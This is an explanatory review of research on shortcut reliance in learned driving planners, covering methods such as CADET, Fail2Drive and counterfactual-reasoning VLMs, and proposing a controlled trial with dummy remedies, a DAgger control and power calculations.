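Researchers can't rearrange traffic on real roads and have the expert drive again, so Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use physics in *CADET* to judge whether an object could matter. Their method tests a trained planner without labels or retraining.

Planners such as SparseDrive represent each detected object by a list of numbers called a query. CADET removes query i, runs the planning stage again, and measures how far the plan f moves:

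rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e)‖.

Q is the full set of queries, and e is the car's own state. Dividing each movement rᵢ by the largest in the scene gives a relative influence, Iᵢ = rᵢ / maxⱼ rⱼ.

Each object also gets a physical-plausibility score,

ρᵢ = cᵢ · max(πᵢ, τᵢ) · ωᵢ.

Here c is the detector's confidence, π is how much the object and its predicted movement overlap with the car's path, and ω is a weight for the type of object, higher for pedestrians and cyclists. The urgency τ is 1 − TTC/T_max, kept between 0 and 1, where TTC is the time to collision and T_max is the longest time that counts as urgent. Taking the larger of π and τ protects a car directly ahead even when both cars are moving at the same speed and no collision is due.

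The reliance score combines the two:

PCRᵢ = Iᵢ · (1 − ρᵢ) · (1 + λσᵢ).

The last factor raises the score if an object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain. It equals 1 when only one frame is available. CADET sets the score to 0 if ρ is at least 0.6, and flags an object if its score exceeds 0.5.

In this invented example, T_max is 6 seconds, every ω is 1, and the car ahead is 3 seconds from a collision.

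| Object | Plan moves by | I | c | π | τ | ρ | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 4.5 m | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Mailbox beside the road | 5.0 m | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.96 |
| Tree | 0.05 m | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

CADET flags only the mailbox. Influence alone would also flag the car ahead, and plausibility alone would flag the tree, which the planner already ignores. Because the influence score I is a share of the largest movement, some object always scores 1, even if the plan moves by only a centimetre. Comparing a planner before and after a remedy therefore requires the raw distances r.

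Guo and colleagues first tested CADET on 400 synthetic scenes with a hand-written planner, which they had programmed to brake for every mailbox, and for billboards in sunny weather. CADET found the objects behind these shortcuts with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for influence alone. (F1 combines the share of flagged objects that are correct with the share of shortcuts found.) Influence alone found slightly more of the shortcut objects, but only 34 per cent of the objects it flagged were correct.

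This is a confounded environment, like the Atari games with an action printed on the screen. The planted cues are mostly stationary objects beside the road, and the plausibility formula treats such objects as irrelevant, so some of the agreement results from the test's design.

### What the formula found on nuScenes

The researchers then tested SparseDrive on 81 nuScenes frames. Removing a physically relevant road user changed the plan by 4.6 per cent on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5 per cent, a ratio of about 9.5. But removing the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 4.8 per cent on average, about as much as removing a typical relevant one.

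That last comparison is between a maximum and an average. Each frame had about 40 irrelevant road users, so the largest effect will usually be well above the typical one. The ratio, on the other hand, can make the planner look too good, because many small effects can add up. Deleting all the irrelevant road users together changed the plan by about 11 per cent, more than twice the effect of one relevant road user if both figures use the same scale. The researchers acknowledge that their method can miss a shortcut spread thinly over many objects.

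Masking the flagged objects raised SparseDrive's average open-loop error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues take this change of under 0.1 metres as evidence that open-loop error does not reflect causal reliance. Other work on nuScenes agrees with this conclusion, but this experiment supports it only weakly. Their own stability measure also barely changed, from 0.887 to 0.896, so there may have been little for either measure to detect. They did not run the masked planner in closed loop.

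### A test that cannot fail

Stability here means 1 minus the average change in the plan when the test deletes irrelevant objects. If a repair hides a tree and a mailbox from the planner and the test then deletes them, the plan cannot change, because the planner already couldn't see them. The score is a perfect 1 even if hiding them was a mistake.

Guo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on their synthetic scenes and proposed two alternatives. One deletes objects that are irrelevant by the scene's design, without using the plausibility score. The other inserts a new irrelevant object and reruns the planner and the repair.

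| Objects the repair masks | Circular test | Independent deletion | New object inserted | Share masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 | 0% |
| All implausible ones | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 67% |
| Those flagged by CADET | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 13% |

The better tests no longer guarantee a perfect score, but hiding two thirds of the scene still gives a planner an advantage on them, because a planner that saw no objects would be perfectly stable. The researchers also changed a relevant object, for example by making the car ahead brake, and counted how often the plan changed in the right direction. The share was 69 per cent without masking, and the same with either repair in the table. When the repair masked the most influential objects regardless of plausibility, the share fell to 17 per cent.

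nuScenes has no independent labels, so only the circular test was possible, and even the small gain in stability measured there is an upper limit on the true gain. The evidence from GABRIL's activation maps and *CAR Planner*'s attention weights is circular in a similar way.

### The ball before the child

The plausibility formula has no term for whether an object is evidence of something the car cannot yet see. For example, a ball lying still at the kerb would score close to 0, because it cannot hit the car and is not in the car's path. A careful driver slows down anyway, because a child may run after the ball. If a planner had learned to do the same, CADET would flag the ball as a shortcut, and masking it would remove a good reason to brake.

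Human labellers could recognise such a cause, but in the Waymo test they were not asked to trace chains of influence in ambiguous cases. In a queue of five cars, for instance, they had to mark only the car directly in front of the Waymo car, although braking by the first car in the queue would eventually affect the Waymo car too. The crowd simulator handles chains between the people it contains because they all react when it reruns the scene. To handle the chain from a ball to a child, it would need a rule linking the two.

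CADET made a milder version of the same error in the synthetic tests. It occasionally flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in, because the vehicle's current position and speed did not yet make it a hazard.

### Explaining a decision without its cause

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning, which seems to make it easier to find out what they rely on. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested whether one kind of written reasoning reflects causal understanding. They trained five vision-language models on accident and ordinary driving videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. One version of each model first wrote a counterfactual question and answer, such as whether the collision would have happened if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal. The other version went straight from describing the scene to deciding.

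The researchers then hid part of the video just before the collision. They masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their decision most often when the cause was hidden. These are the results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one of the five models:

| Measure | Without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when it should stop | 21.7 | 45.7 |
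| Correct when it should keep speed | 59.3 | 45.1 |
| Stops or slows in normal videos | 25.0 | 69.0 |
| Changes its decision when the cause is hidden | 45.7 | 52.4 |
| Changes its decision when an irrelevant object is hidden | 45.7 | 54.6 |
| Changes its decision when background is hidden | 45.8 | 51.9 |

A test of only emergencies would have shown a large improvement. The other rows show that the model had become more cautious everywhere, without becoming more sensitive to the cause of the accident. Further training with reinforcement learning did not remove the bias. The masks may have disturbed the models, since hiding only background changed almost half of the decisions, but that would not explain why hiding the cause had no extra effect.

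Oh and Lee call the written reasoning a linguistic shortcut. Their results are better evidence that the models lacked causal understanding than that particular words drove their decisions. When they added text to normal videos, the counterfactual version of Qwen chose to stop or slow down in 72 per cent of cases with hazard-related text and 79 per cent with neutral text, so words about danger cannot explain the caution on their own. Another model had written most of the training labels. A check of 100 samples found serious errors in 14, but the other 86 showed broadly the same shift.

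The bias could even improve an open-loop score, because most nuScenes driving is straight and a model that rarely turns can still have a low average error. In a separate test on ordinary driving, when the human driver moved at least half a metre sideways, a model trained with counterfactuals did so in 5.6 per cent of cases, compared with 18.9 per cent for a model trained without them.

In *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, Cho, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning that refers to the right objects does not by itself ensure good driving. Alpamayo-1.5 had this problem when it represented an obstacle correctly but planned a path into it. Cho, Zhou and colleagues designed a planner in which the objects named in the reasoning directly correct the path.

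### Does a steadier plan mean better driving?

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) also tests models by changing one thing, but does so in closed-loop driving. It has 100 pairs of CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but the second has one targeted change. Some changes, such as a cone in the next lane, should make no difference to how the model drives. Others, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian would normally be, require the model to respond to something new.

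| Planner | Driving score, original | Driving score, changed | Success rate, original | Success rate, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 24.7 | 24.5 | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| SimLingo | 82.6 | 71.7 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 87.8 | 73.3 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 95.6 | 94.0 | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Among the learned planners, TCP had the smallest drop in driving score, but it also had the lowest score on both sets of routes. PlanT 2.0's score dropped far more and was still much higher. A remedy could likewise make a planner less sensitive to changes just by making it drive worse overall.

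The fall in PlanT 2.0's success rate supports the earlier finding that the model's reactions depend on familiar arrangements of objects. The fall does not measure shortcuts alone, because many of the changed routes require skills that the training data hardly cover. The four strongest learned planners had their largest losses on routes that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. The routes with irrelevant objects test for a shortcut more directly, since a planner that could drive the original route already has every skill it needs for the changed one.

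## What experiment would settle whether the remedies transfer?

Researchers could test whether a remedy transfers by training the same planner with and without it on three versions of the same recordings, with the shortcut weakened, unchanged or strengthened. If the remedy works by weakening the shortcut, it should help most where the shortcut is strong and hardly at all where it is weak. Researchers would also need to compare the remedy with a dummy remedy and with a method that ought to work, and to test on about 500 closed-loop routes, more than twice as many as Bench2Drive has.

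### Three versions of the same recordings

Suppose the planner drives from cameras and also receives the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle. State dropout, which hides each of these readings at random during training, is a good first remedy to try because several groups have already tested it and a dummy version is easy to build.

The misleading cue is the persistence of the expert's actions. In the CARLA recordings that Chuang and colleagues used, the squared change in action from one step to the next was below 0.001 in 68.8 per cent of steps and at least 0.1 in only 9.0 per cent. If real recordings also had marked changes in 9 per cent of frames, researchers could vary that share threefold in each direction:

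| Version | Frames with a marked change | Frames in which copying works |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 27% | 73% |
| As found | 9% | 91% |
| Strengthened | 3% | 97% |

They would do this by sampling the video around each change more densely in some versions than in others. Every version would have the same number of frames, from the same drives, showing the same events, so that a difference in towns or traffic could not explain the result. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) varied a misleading cue in two sets of images in a similar way, and its measure of the difficulty the cue caused rose with the cue's strength.

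The open question is whether the remedy works on the cues that real recordings contain. An icon drawn on the image would be easier to control, but a trial with one would show only that the remedy works on a planted cue.

A drawback of resampling is that the strengthened version contains fewer frames that show how to set off or brake, so any method that makes better use of scarce examples might help more on that version. The dummy remedy has to rule out this explanation.

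### What each explanation predicts

The gains in this table are invented. They are percentage points of closed-loop success over the same planner without a remedy.

| Explanation | Weakened | As found | Strengthened | Dummy remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The remedy weakens the shortcut | 1 | 5 | 9 | Little or no gain |
| The remedy reduces overfitting in general | 5 | 5 | 5 | Similar gain |
| The remedy makes better use of scarce examples | 1 | 5 | 9 | Similar gain |
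| The remedy does not transfer | 0 | 0 | 0 | No gain |

A toy experiment in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) isolates the pattern in the first row. An ordinary classifier could use an object's shape, which determined the label, or its colour, which agreed with the label in training but disagreed with it in the test. As the agreement in training rose from 50 to 98 per cent, this classifier's test accuracy fell to 14 per cent, while that of a classifier that used only shape stayed near 85 per cent.

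With more realistic data, remedies may help only when the misleading correlation is extremely strong. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that specialised methods significantly beat plain training only under that condition, and that they still performed poorly. A driving trial that doesn't include a version with a strengthened correlation could therefore miss a remedy that works. If a remedy helped only in that version, it would work as intended but do little for planners trained on ordinary recordings.

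The causal explanation also predicts that the gain will be larger where reliance on the speed reading falls more. To measure reliance, researchers could change the speed reading from zero to 2 m/s at moments just after a light has turned green. The planner should go in both cases, so one that goes only with the false reading relies too much on speed. The test should use false readings because dropout trains the planner on missing ones, which would make a test with missing readings partly circular, like the one that Guo and colleagues criticised.

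### A dummy remedy

A dummy remedy changed how researchers interpreted a similar result in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. These models often guess from the question alone, for example by giving the most common answer to "what colour" questions. Two methods, HINT and SCR, were meant to correct this by training the model to respond to the parts of the picture that people marked as relevant.

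Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with irrelevant and random parts of the picture. These are the accuracies for HINT, in per cent, on a test in which the common answers differ from those in training and on one in which they stay the same:

| Parts of the picture used in training | Common answers differ | Common answers stay the same |
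|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Parts that people marked | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant parts | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| Random parts | 48.1 | 59.5 |

The dummy versions improved results as much as the real one. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by making the training data harder to fit, so the models guessed less from the question. Like the real method, the dummies helped only when guessing was misleading. So a gain that grows with the strength of the cue is not enough to show that a remedy works for the reason its designers give.

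*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that the training and tests were flawed. Many questions were about objects that the model's image features did not represent properly, and on average more than half of the objects that one common procedure labelled relevant were irrelevant. With labels that poor, a real remedy may do no better than a dummy. State dropout avoids this problem because it needs no labels, but anyone testing AutoFocus-IL or GABRIL would have to check the labels first.

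For the driving trial, the dummy could hide random parts of the current camera image, which shows little of the car's own motion. It should hide them often enough to raise the training error by the same amount as the real remedy. Hiding parts of the image might also make the planner worse at noticing pedestrians, which would make the real remedy look good by comparison. Researchers should therefore compare both versions with the plain planner as well as with each other.

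### Training on the planner's own mistakes

If neither the remedy nor the dummy raises the success rate, the remedy may be useless, or the routes may not be able to reveal an improvement. A positive control, a method that ought to work, can distinguish these cases. DAgger is the obvious choice. It trains the planner on an expert's corrections of its mistakes, and a rule-based program with exact knowledge of the simulated traffic could supply those corrections.

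DAgger brought only modest gains in Chuang and colleagues' CARLA experiments, so researchers should run a pilot, adding expert answers until DAgger clearly improves driving on a separate set of routes. If DAgger then brings no gain on the main routes, something is wrong with the trial.

DAgger needs to be tested only on the unaltered recordings. The plain planner, the remedy and the dummy are each trained on all three versions, which makes ten kinds of planner in total.

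### Equal tuning and the lesson of DomainBed

In image classification, tuning all methods equally removed most of the apparent advantage of specialised methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which tests how well classifiers handle kinds of image missing from their training data. In one of its seven data sets, for example, a model trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then classifies sketches.

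Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared plain training with eight specialised methods. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. Plain training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy, and the specialised methods averaged between 65.5 and 67.2 per cent.

How the researchers chose the settings made a large difference on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a deliberately misleading cue. When they chose settings using images like those in training, a method called invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8 per cent and plain training scored 52.0. When they used images like those in the test, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2 per cent and plain training scored 58.5.

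The same could happen in driving. Dropout tends to worsen open-loop predictions, so choosing its rate by open-loop error would favour very little dropout. Each kind of planner should instead be tuned in closed loop on separate routes, with the same number of settings and the same number of drives. This includes the plain planner, because a poorly tuned baseline can make any remedy look good.

DomainBed's finding has held up only in part. In the results that *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists for the data set with photographs and sketches, several older methods still do no better than plain training (83.8 per cent), but three newer ones beat it by 1.4 to 2.6 points. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of about 2 to 4 points for a causal method on three DomainBed data sets. However, its plain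 baseline scored only 62.2 per cent on the photograph and sketch set, against 85.7 in the original DomainBed study. When the whole network was fine-tuned and tested on photographs, the causal method scored 95.0 per cent and plain training 95.1. Photographs leave little room for improvement, so this does not show that the gains would also vanish on sketches.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains, but their tables show more mixed results. The best method beat plain training by 1 point at judging sentiment, by 5 at recognising actions in kitchen videos from three kinds of input, and by 8 at diagnosing faults in motors. One method, MBCD, came first on the kitchen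 videos when it used pictures and sound, but last at diagnosing motor faults.

A more basic objection is that most of these tests do not test shortcuts. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that, apart from Colored MNIST, DomainBed's data sets were not designed to test misleading correlations. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks never change the misleading cue in a way that hurts models relying on it. Removing the cue then brings no benefit, and plain training scores higher. DomainBed is therefore weak evidence that shortcut remedies are useless, though it remains good evidence that unequal tuning can create false gains.

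### Routes on which copying goes wrong

The test routes should take place in simulated views of real streets, because the planner learned from real images. They should be closed-loop, since Löwens and colleagues showed that a planner can score well on NAVSIM without seeing the current traffic. Three groups of routes would be enough:

- **Setting off.** The car is waiting, and the light turns green or the queue moves.
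- **Sudden hazards.** The car is driving steadily when an inserted pedestrian or vehicle enters its path.
- **Ordinary driving.** The same places without the inserted road user, where carrying on is right.

The planner should drive for several seconds before anything happens, so that the speed reading reflects its own driving instead of the human driver's.

Averaging over all routes could hide gains that occur mainly when the car sets off or meets a sudden hazard. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used image benchmarks and found coherent groups of test images on which models did worse the better they did on familiar data. Some of these groups made up more than half of a test set. Researchers running the driving experiment should define their groups of driving situations before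 seeing any results, because searching afterwards could turn up a favourable group by chance.

Two checks would show whether the routes are suitable. First, Bell and colleagues require that plain training fail where the cue misleads, so the plain planner should do worse on hazard and setting-off routes after training on the strengthened recordings. Second, the argument about misspecified benchmarks implies that if the planners that best predict held-out recordings also drive these routes best, the routes probably do not expose the shortcut.

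### How many routes?

*CausalVAD* provides a realistic size for the effect, since its success rate on Bench2Drive was 19.42 per cent against 14.18 for its baseline. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If each planner drives its own independent set of routes, each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
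= 7.84 × (0.1217 + 0.1565) / 0.0524² ≈ 794 routes.

A trial on Bench2Drive's 220 routes would have only about a 31 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

Both planners can drive the same routes, however, and this reduces the number needed. Routes that both finish or both fail say nothing about which is better. Let b be the share of routes that only the remedied planner finishes and c the share that only the plain planner finishes. The number of routes is then

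n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

The difference b − c is 5.24 percentage points in every row of this table:

| Only the plain planner finishes (c) | Only the remedied planner finishes (b) | Routes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% (results unrelated) | 16.7% | 794 |
| 5% | 10.2% | 427 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 313 |
| 1% | 6.2% | 199 |

Bench2Drive's 220 routes would be enough only if the remedy hardly ever caused a failure on a route that the plain planner could finish. That seems unlikely, because several remedies have reduced stalling but increased collisions. It is safer to assume that c is 5 per cent.

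Related routes also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If results within each of Bench2Drive's groups of five similar routes had a correlation of 0.1, the 220 routes would provide as much information as 220 / (1 + 4 × 0.1) ≈ 157 independent ones. Adding new places and situations is therefore more informative than adding variations on existing ones, and the analysis should treat related routes as a group.

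### Why more routes cannot replace more seeds

All these figures come from comparing two particular trained planners. A claim about the remedy has to hold for other training runs too, so each kind of planner needs to be trained with several random seeds.

To detect a gain of 5.24 points with 80 per cent power, the standard error of the difference between planners must be at most 5.24 / 2.8 = 1.87 points. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, then with five seeds per planner this variation alone produces a standard error of 3 × √(2/5) = 1.90 points, which is too large however many routes are tested.

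If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, five seeds contribute only 0.63 points of error, and the trial needs about 13 per cent more routes than the table shows. With c at 5 per cent, that is about 480 routes, so 500 is a reasonable target. Researchers should measure the variation between seeds in the pilot before they choose the number of seeds or routes.

The main prediction is about the difference between two gains, such as 9 points on the strengthened recordings and 1 point on the weakened ones. The standard error of this difference is about √2 times that of a single gain, or 2.64 points. A difference of 8 points would be about three standard errors, so 500 routes would also be enough to detect it. A difference of 4 points would be only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be missed.

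### Cost and realism

Dong and colleagues tried the default and ten random settings for each method, which takes less compute than DomainBed's search. The driving trial could do the same and then train five fresh seeds with the best setting, because the best run in a search does well partly by luck. Ten kinds of planner would then need 10 × (11 + 5) = 160 training runs.

Training *CausalVAD* took 60 passes through nuScenes on eight consumer graphics cards. If each run took two days on a machine with eight such cards, the whole trial would need 320 machine-days, or about a month on eleven machines. The final test would add 10 × 5 × 500 = 25,000 drives. This would be a lot of computing for a university group but not for a company that develops self-driving cars. Building 500 realistic scenes could be harder, since the RealEngine tests by Löwens and colleagues had only 63.

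A cheaper pilot could use CARLA, where researchers can generate as many routes as they like. It could start by comparing the plain planner, the remedy and the dummy on only the weakened and strengthened recordings. A clear result would justify repeating the trial with real images, but could not replace that trial, because CARLA's expert program may be more predictable than a person.

Simulated views of real streets have weaknesses too. If errors in the images make every planner miss pedestrians, a remedy is unlikely to help. If the inserted road users always give way, the test would miss both hesitant and reckless driving. The positive control would reveal the first problem if DAgger also failed to help, but it might not reveal the second.

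### Has anyone compared a remedy on a real road?

No published on-road test appears to compare the same driving model with and without a shortcut remedy. Hawke, Shen and colleagues at the self-driving company Wayve came closest in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019). They trained models on about 30 hours of human driving and tested them on European city streets, over 35 kilometres in all.

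Hawke and colleagues gave one model optical flow, a measure of how each part of the image moves between frames. Flow reveals the car's own motion, which makes copying possible, so they added random noise to the flow features in about half of the training examples. The noise was meant to let the model use motion without depending on it. They present this as a solution to causal confusion.

The nine models in their comparison include one without flow and one with both flow and noise, but none with flow and no noise. The comparison can therefore show whether adding motion information and the remedy together helped, but not what the remedy contributed. They also corrupted the side-camera features in training to stop the model from relying on misleading details, and again included no model that used those features uncorrupted.

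Their distance was also too short to detect a small effect. Suppose a safety driver has to intervene once per kilometre with the plain model and 0.8 times with the remedied one. If interventions are independent, detecting the difference with 80 per cent power takes about 7.84 × (1 + 0.8) / 0.2² = 353 kilometres for each model. A fair test would alternate the models on the same streets in random order, without telling the safety driver which was driving.

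Hawke and colleagues also found that their basic model drove significantly better in the company's simulator than on the road. A remedy's gain could therefore be larger or smaller on the road than in simulation. If the simulated trial gave a clear result, the natural next step would be to test only the plain and remedied planners on the road.

### Which results would count against each side?

The idea that state dropout works by weakening shortcuts would be wrong if it helped as much on the weakened recordings as on the strengthened ones, or if the dummy helped as much as the real remedy. A higher success rate without a fall in reliance on shortcuts would also be evidence against this explanation, though engineers would still want to use the remedy.

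Reliance on the shortcut might instead fall without the success rate rising. If DAgger improved driving on the same routes, this would suggest that the shortcut was real but did little harm to the planner's driving, or that dropout also removed useful information. The ordinary routes could help distinguish these explanations, because a planner that had lost useful information should do worse there.

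Sceptics who attribute the gains to general regularisation would have to change their minds if the gain grew with the strength of the cue, came mainly from starting from a stop and sudden hazards, and did not appear with the dummy. A clear gain on the unaltered recordings as well would show that the remedies help outside small test tasks.

With a standard error of 1.87 points, an observed gain of zero would not rule out a true gain of up to about 3.7 points. Ruling out gains above 2 points would require a standard error of about 1 point, which would take more than three times as many routes and seeds.

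Even a clear success would not settle whether de Haan et al. or Spencer et al. diagnosed the problem correctly, and it would apply only to state dropout. Residual prediction, attention guidance and CausalVAD's feature correction would each need a separate trial with its own dummy.
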